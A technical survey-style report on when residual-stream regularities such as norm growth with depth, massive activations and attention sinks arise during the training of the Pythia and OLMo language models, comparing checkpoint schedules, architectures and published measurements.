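# When regularities in the residual stream appear during the training of Pythia and OLMo

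## What do the released checkpoints let one measure?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process each token as a long list of numbers that passes through a stack of similar layers. Training changes the network's weights slightly in each of hundreds of thousands of updates, called *training steps*. Most developers who publish a model release only the final weights, but EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the Allen Institute for AI also released copies of the Pythia and OLMo weights from many points in training, called *checkpoints*.

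In a trained transformer, a token's residual stream vector changes in regular ways from layer to layer. For example, its overall size changes, and a few of its entries become enormous. One can establish that these regularities exist from the finished model alone, but one needs checkpoints saved during training to find out when they arose and whether they did so gradually or suddenly.

### The residual stream

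A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of *d* numbers called coordinates. The width *d* is 512 in the Pythia model with 70 million parameters (individual weights) and 5,120 in the one with 12 billion. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, or blocks, each with two parts. *Attention* brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. The resulting running sum at each token position is the *residual stream*.

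In symbols, block number *l* does this:

h_l = h_(l−1) + F_l(Norm(h_(l−1)))

Here h_(l−1) is the vector that enters the block, F_l stands for attention and MLP together, and h_l is the vector that the next block receives. The sequence of vectors from h_0 to the last layer, in one fixed model, is the token's *residual trajectory*. After the last layer, a final normalisation and an output matrix turn the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

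Norm is a rescaling step. The standard version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean from the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, after which the model usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. A simpler version, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. In both versions, doubling every coordinate of h leaves Norm(h) unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. So in the formula above, each block receives roughly only the direction of the residual stream, not its length. The length still matters because an addition of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

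### Depth and training time

The formula has one index, the layer, and checkpoints add a second, the training step. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) uses h_(l,t)(x) for the output vectors of block *l* at training step *t* on input text *x*. Varying *l* with *t* fixed gives a trajectory through one frozen model, while varying *t* with *l* fixed gives the history of one layer during training.

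Depth and training step are easy to confuse because the same words describe both. "The norm grows" can mean that vectors are longer in later layers or that vectors at every layer lengthen during training. An "early" peak may be in layer 3 or at step 3,000. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by treating depth as the time axis of a dynamical system and training step as a control parameter, a quantity set before the system runs.

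The regularities are all patterns along depth. Finding the training step at which each one appears requires a criterion, such as a threshold on some ratio. The measured *onset* is the first checkpoint that meets the criterion, and the true onset lies between that checkpoint and the one before.

The choice of vectors also matters, and studies differ on it. Gallego-Feliciano's group take the largest value over every position in the text. Before measuring, Song's group discard the first few tokens of each document and any others whose vectors are far longer than the document's median. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, use only the last token of each text, mostly at the last layer. An oddity confined to the first token would dominate the measurements of Gallego-Feliciano's group but be absent from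 those of the other two, which exclude that token.

### Four regularities

The *residual norm* is the length of a residual-stream vector, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Wider models have longer vectors because they have more coordinates, so to compare models one divides the norm by √d, where d is the number of coordinates. This gives the root mean square, or *RMS*. In a trained model, the norm changes systematically with depth.

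A few coordinates also become extreme. A *massive activation* is an extreme value in one of a few fixed coordinates, at one or a few token positions, usually the first. An *outlier dimension* is a coordinate with extreme values for most inputs, whatever the token. Massive activations tend to occur with *attention sinks*, tokens of little content that receive a large share of the attention from other positions. The usual measure is the *max-to-median ratio*, the largest absolute value in a layer's output divided by the median absolute value. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues quote an earlier rule of thumb that a value is massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. They track the ratio instead of applying these thresholds because the smallest Pythia models have the same kind of spike, but far below both thresholds.

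If a token's vector is (0.5, −1, 1, 40), its norm is √1,602.25, or about 40.03, and dividing by √4 gives an RMS of about 20. The median absolute value is 1, so the max-to-median ratio is 40. Multiplying the vector by ten raises the RMS to about 200 but leaves the ratio at 40. Changing the 40 in the original vector to 1 lowers the RMS to about 0.9 and the ratio to 1. A model's vectors can therefore get longer without the ratio changing, but one extreme coordinate raises both measures. A curve of average norms that includes the first token may largely reflect massive activations.

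The example with four coordinates exaggerates this effect. If 2,048 coordinates have size 1, changing one to 40 raises the RMS only to about 1.3, and changing it to 1,000 raises the RMS to 22. But the rule of thumb picks out values that are this large relative to the rest, so the concern applies to wide models too.

The third regularity concerns the cloud formed by the residual-stream vectors of many tokens at one layer. In trained models, the dimension of this cloud rises to a peak in the middle layers and then falls. Dimension can be measured in two ways. *Intrinsic dimension* is the number of independent directions needed to describe the cloud locally, even where it curves. *Effective rank* is the number of directions over which the cloud as a whole spreads its variance. A rolled-up sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, since a small patch of it is nearly flat, but its variance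 spreads over three directions. The two measures can therefore differ for the same layer.

Finally, one can measure what the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The *logit lens* applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate vector to get a next-token prediction. The *tuned lens* does the same after applying a correction trained separately for each layer. The top prediction often stops changing some way before the last layer. The *convergence layer* is the first layer from which the top prediction stays the same as the final one.

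### The models and their checkpoints

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a version without near-duplicates. They saved every model at initialisation (step 0), at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000, which makes 154 checkpoints per model. All sizes trained on the same data in the same order, so if one size develops a regularity sooner than another, seeing a particular text earlier cannot be the cause.

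The learning rate, which sets how large each update is, also varies with size, falling from 0.001 in the 70-million-parameter model to 0.00012 in the two largest. Larger models are not always deeper, since the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers and the 1-billion-parameter model has 16. The suite now also includes models with 14 and 31 million parameters, and *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training of the five smallest sizes nine times each with new random seeds.

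Each Pythia training step processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. Step 512 therefore comes after about 1.1 billion tokens, step 1,000 after about 2.1 billion, and step 143,000 after about 300 billion.

Early in training, the checkpoints are close together in absolute terms but at their furthest apart in relative terms. Up to step 2,000, each checkpoint has about twice the step number of the one before, so the timing of an onset there is uncertain by a factor of two. At step 100,000 the uncertainty is 1%. Published curves often use fewer checkpoints than were released, because running every one takes a lot of compute. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues plot 37 checkpoints for the 1-billion model. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses 27 per model.

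The three generations of OLMo models train for far longer. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) released more than 500 checkpoints with *OLMo*, one every 1,000 steps. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) report thousands of checkpoints for the second generation in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) announce in *Olmo 3* that they are releasing all intermediate checkpoints for the third.

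| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Tokens in main pretraining | Tokens per step | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 0.3 trillion | 2.1 million | none |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 2 and 2.46 trillion | 4.2 million | 7B: 1,000 further steps with the learning rate falling to zero |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | 3.9, 5 and 6.06 trillion | 4.2 million (7B), 8.4 million (13B, 32B) | mid-training, in runs of 50 to 300 billion tokens |
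| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | 5.93 and 5.5 trillion | 4.2 million (7B), 8.4 million (32B) | mid-training on 100 billion tokens per run, then 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents |

Mid-training is a shorter second stage on higher-quality text with more mathematics, during which the learning rate falls to zero. It makes changes late in training harder to interpret. The finished OLMo 2 models at 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters are averages of the weights from three or four separate mid-training runs, and Ettinger and colleagues averaged two such runs for the 32-billion OLMo 3. No single run produced the averaged weights, so a jump between the last checkpoint and the final model may come from the averaging. In the 7-billion OLMo 3, step counts are also not directly comparable across the two stages, because a mid-training step processes half as many tokens as a pretraining step.

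The lack of early OLMo checkpoints is a bigger problem. In the first OLMo generation, the earliest trained checkpoint is at step 1,000, after about 4.2 billion tokens. Pythia reaches that count at step 2,000 and has eleven earlier trained checkpoints. If a regularity arises in OLMo's first 4.2 billion tokens, it is already present in the earliest trained checkpoint, so one can conclude only that it began by then.

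Pythia's behaviour changes during those first few billion tokens. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that the probabilities of correctly inflected words start to climb by about 100 million tokens, around step 48, which falls between the checkpoints at steps 32 and 64. They note that OLMo 3 has no released checkpoints near that point. Van der Wal's group found that the smaller Pythia models begin to give non-random answers to test questions at around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. These are changes in behaviour, not in the residual stream, but the internal vectors probably change during this period too. Any of the four regularities could first appear in this window.

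The main pretraining runs of the three larger OLMo 2 models total roughly 2.2 million steps, so "thousands" of checkpoints would suggest an average spacing of about 1,000 steps or somewhat less. If the spacing is even, the first trained checkpoint comes at about 4 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8 billion for the two larger ones, which is no earlier than in the first generation of OLMo.

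Someone could fill this gap by re-running the first thousand steps of the 1-billion-parameter model and saving checkpoints as often as they liked, because Groeneveld and colleagues released the training code and everything needed to reconstruct each batch. The re-run would be about 0.2% as long as the original run.

Even where both families have checkpoints, there is no neutral way to match them. Matching by tokens pairs Pythia's step 2,000 with OLMo's step 1,000, so Pythia's weights have been updated twice as many times. The 7-billion OLMo is also only a fifth of the way through its *warm-up*, the initial period when the learning rate rises to its peak. Matching by fraction of training is worse, because a tenth of the way through, Pythia has processed 30 billion tokens and the 7-billion OLMo 3 has processed 593 billion, nearly twice as many as Pythia processes in its entire training. Matching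 by tokens seems the least bad choice, provided the step count is also given.

### How the architectures differ

The update formula given earlier describes Pythia well. The OLMo models depart from it, in ways that bear on every measurement of norms and outliers. Writing h for the vector that enters a block and m for an intermediate result, the versions are:

| Family | What one block computes |
|---|---|
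| Pythia | h + Attention(LayerNorm(h)) + MLP(LayerNorm(h)) |
| OLMo | m = h + Attention(LayerNorm(h)), then m + MLP(LayerNorm(m)) |
| OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 | m = h + RMSNorm(Attention(h)), then m + RMSNorm(MLP(m)) |

In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input vector, and the block adds their outputs together. Biderman and colleagues chose this design because it speeds up training. They used it at every size for consistency, although the general advice is against it for models below 6 billion parameters. In the OLMo models, the MLP runs after attention, and its input includes attention's output.

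The first OLMo models use a non-parametric LayerNorm, which has no learned gain or bias. From OLMo 2 on, the model normalises the outputs of attention and the MLP instead of their inputs. Both now receive the raw residual stream, and the learned gain directly sets the size of what each adds to it. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 also use *query-key normalisation*. Attention compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from others, and these models apply RMSNorm to both before the comparison, which keeps the attention scores from becoming too large. Walsh and colleagues made these changes to stop spikes in the training loss. For the same reason, they stopped applying *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, to the token embeddings, the vectors with which the residual stream begins.

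Two smaller differences affect particular measurements. Pythia has separate matrices for turning tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, while the 1-billion-parameter model of the first OLMo generation uses one matrix for both, so its logit lens uses the transpose of the input matrix. In OLMo 3, three out of four layers can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. In those layers, tokens beyond the first 4,096 cannot attend to the first token, so it cannot serve as their attention sink.

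Secondary descriptions of these architectures are not always reliable. Li and colleagues, who analyse Pythia and OLMo 2 together, list OLMo 2 as normalising before each layer and Pythia as using learned position embeddings. According to the teams that built the models, OLMo 2 normalises the outputs of layers and Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which encode position by rotating the query and key vectors. These errors should not affect Li and colleagues' measurements, which come from the released weights, but they would mislead anyone who used their table to explain why the two families differ.

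## Do residual norms grow during training?

Residual norms grow from layer to layer in most models measured so far. Whether residual values and weights also grow during training depends on the model and the statistic. In Pythia, the weights and the largest residual values rise and then mostly decline. In the one OLMo model with a detailed published study, typical weights and typical residual values both shrink.

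### From layer to layer

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran prompts through a range of fully trained models and recorded the residual norm at every layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grew by a factor of about 1.045 per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total.

Steady exponential growth seems odd at first, because each block receives a normalised vector. Late and early blocks therefore get inputs of the same size, yet a late block's output has to be several times larger to maintain the 4.5% growth. Heimersheim and Turner considered two explanations. Later blocks might have larger weights, or their inputs might differ in some way that normalisation doesn't remove. For example, later inputs might combine more separate features, and a block might produce a larger output when more features are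 present.

To tell these apart, they fed random vectors of a standard size into each MLP. The outputs still grew with depth, and between layers 30 and 43 they grew at the same rate as outputs from real text, which favours the weights as the explanation. In attention, the matrices that determine what each head adds to the stream also grew at roughly the expected rate. But the fit is loose, because random inputs activated about four times as many MLP neurons as real text did and produced much larger outputs, and none of the individual MLP weight matrices grew at the expected rate.

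Their favoured explanation for why the norm grows is that outgrowing an earlier write is easier than cancelling it. Suppose an early layer has added a vector v that later layers no longer need. To erase it, a later block would have to add −v at exactly the right length, but normalisation has removed the information about how long v is. Adding the new information at a slightly larger size is easier, and v then makes up a smaller share of the total. They did not test this directly, and they found that the norm fell with depth in some of EleutherAI's models, which counts against the explanation as a general rule. In a footnote to that result, they suggest that the Pythia models may have learned to predict the normalisation factor well enough to cancel earlier writes.

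A block can lengthen the stream by 4.5% with an addition only 4.5% as long as the stream if both point the same way, but an addition at right angles must be about 30% as long. In GPT-2 XL, additions of the measured size would have produced far less growth than was observed if their directions had been unrelated to the stream's, so they must point partly in the same direction as the stream.

Later work found that the norm also grows over depth in newer models. According to *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), it rises by a factor of 4.3 across the analysed layers of GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. The outputs of attention and the MLPs grow more slowly than the stream, so later layers have less influence on its direction than earlier ones.

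The first token needs separate treatment. It cannot attend to anything else, so its vector is the same in every text that begins with the same token, and a model can learn to cancel parts of it precisely. Heimersheim and Turner found irregular norm curves for first tokens. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report that the first token's norm spikes to 310 times the usual length at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, and to 11 times at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12B. In a text of 2,048 tokens, one vector 310 times as long as the rest raises the mean norm by about 15% but multiplies the root mean square by almost seven. Two studies of the same checkpoint could therefore disagree just because one included the first token or averaged the norms differently.

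### The weights

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, examined 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters. They found that the norm of the encoder's weights, excluding embeddings, grew almost exactly in proportion to the square root of the training step. Norms grew faster in later layers than in earlier ones.

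There is a simple argument for the square root. Write θ_t for the list of all weights at step t and δ_t for the update. If every update is at right angles to the current weights, Pythagoras's theorem gives

|θ_(t+1)|² = |θ_t|² + |δ_t|²

If the updates also have roughly constant length, the squared norm rises by about the same amount at each step, so the norm grows as √t. In T5, the cosine similarity between update and weights climbed to about 0.15 early on and then decayed towards zero, so the two were close to perpendicular. The constant length depends on T5's learning rate, which falls as 1/√t. Merrill and colleagues assume that the length of an update is proportional to the learning rate times the weight norm, so the growth in the norm cancels the fall in the learning rate. The measured updates lengthened slightly over time.

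The argument depends on the schedule, so it gives no reason to expect √t growth in Pythia or OLMo, which used other schedules and another optimiser. Recent runs of models more like them show a different pattern. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that, in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the norms of the attention projections rose quickly during warm-up and fell as the learning rate decayed. In the run behind *OPEN-1B* (2026), the query and key weights stopped growing somewhere between 120 and 180 billion tokens, and the output matrix peaked near 100 billion and then shrank.

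### Pythia: a rise, a peak and a decline

The fullest account of norms in Pythia is still *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture. It covers models from 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters at 142 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps. The researchers passed a random batch of text from the Pile through each checkpoint and recorded the largest absolute value in the residual stream after each block.

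This maximum rose quickly early in training, peaked and then slowly declined, consistently across model sizes. The norms of the MLP weights followed a similar pattern, peaking between steps 20,000 and 40,000. They declined less in larger models, and in the 1.3-billion-parameter model the curve looked more like a plateau. The norm of the embedding matrix also rose quickly and decayed slowly, but its curve varied more across model sizes. Attention weights varied more between blocks, growing far more in some than in others. Conjecture noticed that many quantities, including the residual maxima, changed behaviour between steps 20,000 and 40,000, and speculated that training has a fast phase followed by a slow one. The proposed explanation for the weight norms is that weight decay takes effect once the weights have reached a workable size.

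Model size may also have an effect. In the 125-million-parameter model, the residual maximum was larger than in a smaller model, peaked later and fell less steeply. But this compares only two curves, both from small models, so it is weak evidence about models with a billion parameters or more.

The maxima were low in the first couple of blocks, high through the middle of the network and low again in the last few blocks. Heimersheim and Turner suspect this shape comes from the first token and padding. If they are right, the curves mainly track massive activations at a few positions and carry little information about the length of an ordinary token's vector.

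The weight results seem robust to a change of training data. Conjecture's follow-up, *Addendum*, compared models trained on the Pile with models trained on its deduplicated version. The weight norms changed in very similar ways over training, and in the MLPs the timing often matched block by block. The main discrepancy was in the attention weights of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which shifted much more sharply at step 20,000 in the deduplicated run.

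A bigger worry is that Conjecture almost certainly used the first release of Pythia, which EleutherAI later retrained. The post dates from February 2023, its size labels (19M, 125M, 350M, 800M and 1.3B) differ from the current ones, and its evenly spaced checkpoints don't include the early ones at steps 1 to 512. The sweep therefore doesn't cover the first 1,000 steps, when much of the rise may have happened. Its step numbers also apply to today's checkpoints only if each model's batch size and learning-rate schedule stayed the same, so a peak at "step 20,000" can't be assumed for the current models unless someone repeats the measurement. The later peak in the 125M model is also uncertain, because a difference in batch size between two models would be enough to shift one curve relative to the other.

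For the current release, *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) confirms the net growth of the weights. Ding estimated the typical size of the weights in each matrix, ignoring the largest and smallest tenth, for five Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the matrix that produces attention's output, this size grew by a factor of 1.4 to 7.8, depending on the model. Ding measured the weights only at steps 0, 1, 1,000, 10,000 and 143,000, so the measurements would miss a peak at step 30,000.

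### OLMo: typical values shrink and a few grow

*Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* (Merrill, 2024) tested whether the T5 result carried over to OLMo 7B 0724, a later version of the first-generation 7-billion-parameter model. Merrill, who had also led the T5 study, found that it did not. The root mean square and the mean absolute value of all weights outside the embeddings both fell consistently during pretraining.

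For the activations, Merrill took 500 documents from the Pile's validation set, cut each to 2,048 tokens and ran them through the checkpoints. The norm tended to fall over training here too. At any given checkpoint, it was larger in later layers than in early ones, leaving aside the last layer. This is a good reason to keep claims about growth over depth separate from claims about growth over training.

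The last layer's norm flattened off while the others kept falling. Merrill suggests that this is because the last layer's norm affects how confident the predictions are. That is hard to reconcile with the architecture, because this model applies a LayerNorm with no learned gain before the output matrix, which removes the length of the vector. If the recorded vector comes from before the LayerNorm, its length has almost no effect on the predictions. If it comes from after, the LayerNorm fixes its RMS at about 1 at every checkpoint, so we can't learn anything about training from a flat curve.

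While typical values shrank, a few grew. Merrill used two measures of how uneven the values are. The first compares the largest absolute value with the median, and the second compares the root mean square with the mean absolute value. For the activations, both measures rose early in training, most in the embedding layer and the layers just after it. By the end of pretraining, 10 activations in the embedding layer were above the range found at initialisation. Beyond layer 12, each layer had at most one such value and usually none. The weights showed a similar split, but their second measure fell at first and began to rise only after step 40,000.

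A made-up example shows how both trends can hold for the same vector. Take 4,096 coordinates that all start with size 1, so the RMS is 1. Suppose training shrinks 4,086 of them to 0.3 and raises the other ten to 5. The largest value has grown fivefold, and the ratio of maximum to median has gone from 1 to about 17. But the RMS has dropped to 0.39, because ten coordinates are too few to offset the shrinkage in the rest. Those ten would have to exceed about 19 before the RMS rose above its starting value.

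### Do Pythia and OLMo conflict?

| | Pythia, first release | OLMo 7B 0724 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual statistic | largest absolute value after each block | norm at each layer |
| Course over training | rises, peaks, slowly declines | tends to fall, except in the last layer |
| Weight statistic | norms of the MLP weights, block by block | size of all non-embedding weights together |
| Course over training | rises, peaks around steps 20,000 to 40,000, then declines or levels off | falls |

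The Pythia and OLMo results for the residual stream may not conflict, because a maximum and a norm can move in opposite directions. In the example above, the Pythia statistic would rise fivefold while the OLMo statistic would fall by about 60%. Nobody seems to have published the typical residual norm over training for Pythia, or the plain maximum at each checkpoint for OLMo 7B 0724, so the two models can't be compared directly.

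The disagreement about weights looks real, since both studies measured norms. Combining all the weights can hide a rise in one kind of matrix, but that probably does not explain the whole difference. A plausible explanation is that Pythia's weights started below the size at which they settle, while OLMo's started above it. Conjecture proposed that Pythia's weights start far too small, which would explain their early rise. If OLMo's start too large, they would shrink from the outset. Ding's figures for finished models fit this explanation: typical weights are 0.0149 in the 6.9-billion Pythia and 0.0032 in the first-generation 7-billion OLMo. But Ding did not measure OLMo at initialisation, so the part of the explanation about starting sizes remains a guess.

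The OLMo result does not necessarily hold for the whole family. Ding found typical weights of 0.0167 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, about five times as large as in its predecessor, although the two models have the same published peak learning rate and weight decay. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that the output layer's weights grow during training in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Merrill's totals left out the embedding parameters, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but they do not suggest that everything in an OLMo model shrinks.

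More generally, activations can drift either way because predicting the next token well puts almost no constraint on the overall length of the vectors. Normalisation ignores length, so doubling the token embeddings and everything that every block adds to the stream in Pythia or first-generation OLMo would barely change the predictions. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) studies models between 128 and 4,096 coordinates wide and attributes a late growth in the outputs of attention and the MLPs to this lack of constraint. Models of different widths followed a similar growth pattern from different levels, as one would expect if the level is arbitrary.

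The length of a vector affects learning because the gradient that passes back through a normalisation step is inversely proportional to that length, so short vectors produce large gradients. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes residual magnitude as having little effect on the forward computation but a significant effect on the backward one. Merrill had a practical interest in the subject for the same reason, since small activations in early layers, together with the outliers, might have caused the instability that the OLMo team ran into.

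The extremes declined late in training in the first Pythia, but they don't always. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest activation in Ling-mini rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens.

### When does the growth over depth begin?

No published study appears to show when residual norm growth emerges in Pythia or any OLMo model. Such a study would need the typical residual norm at every layer for a series of checkpoints, starting well before step 1,000. Existing measurements are partial.

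Residual norms already grow somewhat with depth before training starts. At initialisation the weights are random, so each block adds a vector of about the same size in an unrelated direction. By the same Pythagorean argument as for T5's weights, with layers in place of steps, the squared norm rises by a constant amount per layer. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) and *Peri-LN* (2025) both describe this linear growth in variance, which is the squared RMS when the coordinates average zero. *Peri-LN* also tracked the variance during training and found that it can come to grow exponentially with depth in models that normalise the inputs of their blocks, as Pythia does.

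Total growth from the first layer to the last is a poor criterion for the onset of exponential growth. Suppose an untrained model has 24 blocks and each adds a vector as long as the original embedding. By the last layer the norm has grown by a factor of √25, or five, about as much as in the trained GPT-2 XL between layers 5 and 41. But the untrained model's growth factor per layer drops from 1.41 at the first block to 1.02 at the last, whereas exponential growth keeps it constant. A sensible onset would be the first checkpoint at which the factor stays roughly constant across the middle layers.

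In small-scale experiments, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained models of several depths for about 1,500 steps and recorded the variance of every layer's output during training. Variance accumulated with depth even this early, and the MLPs' outputs grew faster than attention's. But the runs used batches of 256 sequences, a quarter of Pythia's batch size, and random weights alone would have produced some of the accumulation.

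For Pythia, the closest measurement is of a different quantity, the smallest singular value of the residual-stream vectors, which measures how far they spread in the direction where they spread least. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) computes it for the 1-billion-parameter model. At step 1, the value was already about 12 times as large after the last block as in the embeddings. This ratio rose to about 299 at step 50,000 and ended at about 206. With only eight checkpoints, the peak could lie anywhere between steps 25,000 and 100,000. The smallest singular value can change a lot with little change in the norm, so these ratios do not show that norms grew.

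There is some evidence that the norm's distribution over layers is still changing after the first few hundred steps. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) splits the squared norm in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia into a part explained by a sentence's syntax and a part explained by its meaning. By step 512 the syntactic part had risen sharply, but it was distributed over layers differently than in the finished model. The part explained by meaning grew later, mostly in the central layers. These are only components of the norm, so the total might have reached its final distribution earlier or later than either of them.

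There is even less evidence for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. In *Rethinking Activation Functions*, Peng, Zheng and Liu (2026) ran a fixed set of inputs through released checkpoints of Pythia-410M, OLMo-2-1B and Amber-7B, but they tracked the mean of the coordinates rather than the norm. In representative blocks of all three models, the mean overshot and then receded or reversed, with varying timing and direction. The squared RMS equals the squared mean plus the variance, so an overshoot in the mean adds a temporary bump to the norm, but we can't tell whether the bump is noticeable without knowing the variance. The norms that Heimersheim and Turner report would not include this bump, because their software rewrites each model so that the mean is zero.

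Two recent studies measured the residual stream across checkpoints but used statistics that ignore vector length. Gahtan and colleagues compared layers at checkpoints of three OLMo 2 models and Pythia-1.4B using a similarity score that does not change if all the vectors at one layer are rescaled. Song and colleagues defined both of their coordinates as ratios in which overall scale cancels. Ignoring scale is sensible when comparing models of different sizes, but it means that neither study's results can show when the norm began to grow with depth.

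## When do massive activations appear?

The extreme values in Pythia's residual stream are better documented over training than its norms. They are absent at step 0 and appear at around step 1,000. From about step 4,000, the three largest in the 410-million-parameter model are in the same coordinates as at the end of training. How the extreme values change later depends on the layer, weight decay, and whether one measures the values themselves or their ratio to the median. For OLMo, the best evidence on timing is about attention sinks, which appeared much later in one OLMo model than in Pythia.

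### A definition that fails in small models

Sun, Chen and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They also proposed the rule of thumb given earlier, that a value is massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In one layer of Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. When the input was a short sentence, at most four of the about 40,000 values in a layer were massive. They were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

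These values barely change from one text to another, yet the model depends on them. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero in the layer where they first appear, LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%, and its ability to predict ordinary text collapsed. Setting them to their average values, or zeroing the same number of ordinary values instead, did almost no harm. Massive activations therefore act like constants that the model adds regardless of the input. They are also distinct from outlier dimensions, since the two sets of coordinates did not overlap in either of the LLaMA2 models tested.

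The rule of thumb fails in small models. In the trained Pythia-14M, the top value in layer 3 is far larger than all others, but Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found that it is well below 100 and only about 83 times the median. The ratio is about 2,350 in Pythia-1.4B and 3,200 in Pythia-12B. The cut-off of 100 is also arbitrary, since doubling every value in the stream would raise a 60 to 120 but barely change the predictions. If the cut-off defined onset, the onset date in large models would depend on the scale of their activations, and small models would never have an onset. Tracking the ratio avoids these problems, but a ratio that rises smoothly has no obvious starting point.

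### The tie to attention sinks

In each attention head, a token's attention weights over itself and earlier tokens must add up to one, even when no earlier token is useful. In trained models, most of the weight then goes to the tokens with massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 on, attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them.

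Normalisation explains how a few huge coordinates can have this effect. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), it turns the vector of a token with these coordinates into a sparse and nearly constant one. A head then computes nearly the same key from that vector in every text, so other tokens' queries can reliably match it. Gu, Pang and colleagues found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) that the first token's key in LLaMA3-8B is short but points in much the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which gives it a high attention score. The first token's value vector, the content that attention would copy from it, is also short, so a head that attends mainly to that token adds very little to the residual stream.

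Interventions support the link between massive activations and attention sinks. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in LLaMA3-8B. The massive activation did not form, and the share of heads with a sink on that token fell from 85–100% to zero. Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in every head, giving each head something built in to attend to, and the model developed no massive activations.

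But sinks can exist without massive activations. When Gu and colleagues added a learned key with its value vector fixed at zero, heads put most of their attention on that key, and again no massive activations formed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also mention models in which sinks remained after their intervention. So when sinks appear is good but indirect evidence of when massive activations appear.

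### How the ratio develops in Pythia

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues ran ten random sequences from RedPajama, a public training corpus, through checkpoints of nine Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each of 188 layers, they obtained a curve of the max-to-median ratio over training. Ten sequences seem to be enough, since the standard error of the average was about 2%. There were no massive activations at step 0, so training must produce them.

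Their checkpoints are about 4,000 steps apart, too sparse to date the onset precisely. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues looked at earlier checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B and found that the first token's norm and the share of heads with a sink rose together at around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens.

After the onset, the ratio in shallow and deep layers rises quickly, peaks within the first 60,000 steps and then declines. The ratio reaches its highest values in the middle layers, where it keeps rising at a slowing rate until training ends at step 143,000. In Pythia-1B, the ratio peaks early in layers 1, 2, 3 and 16 and keeps rising in layers 4 to 15. This difference between layers is clearest in models with at least 410 million parameters.

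One formula covers both courses:

f(t) = A exp(−λx) log(x) + K, with x = γt + t0

Here f(t) is the ratio at training step t, and x is rescaled training time, with γ setting the scale and t0 setting the value of x at step 0. The logarithm makes the ratio rise, A sets the height of the rise, and λ sets how quickly the exponential factor damps it. With any positive λ, the ratio eventually falls and settles at K, but it would rise forever if λ were zero.

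The peak comes where the slope is zero, which is where λ x log(x) = 1. The solution is x = exp(W(1/λ)), where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of w·exp(w). Subtracting t0 and dividing by γ converts this into a training step:

t_peak = (exp(W(1/λ)) − t0) / γ

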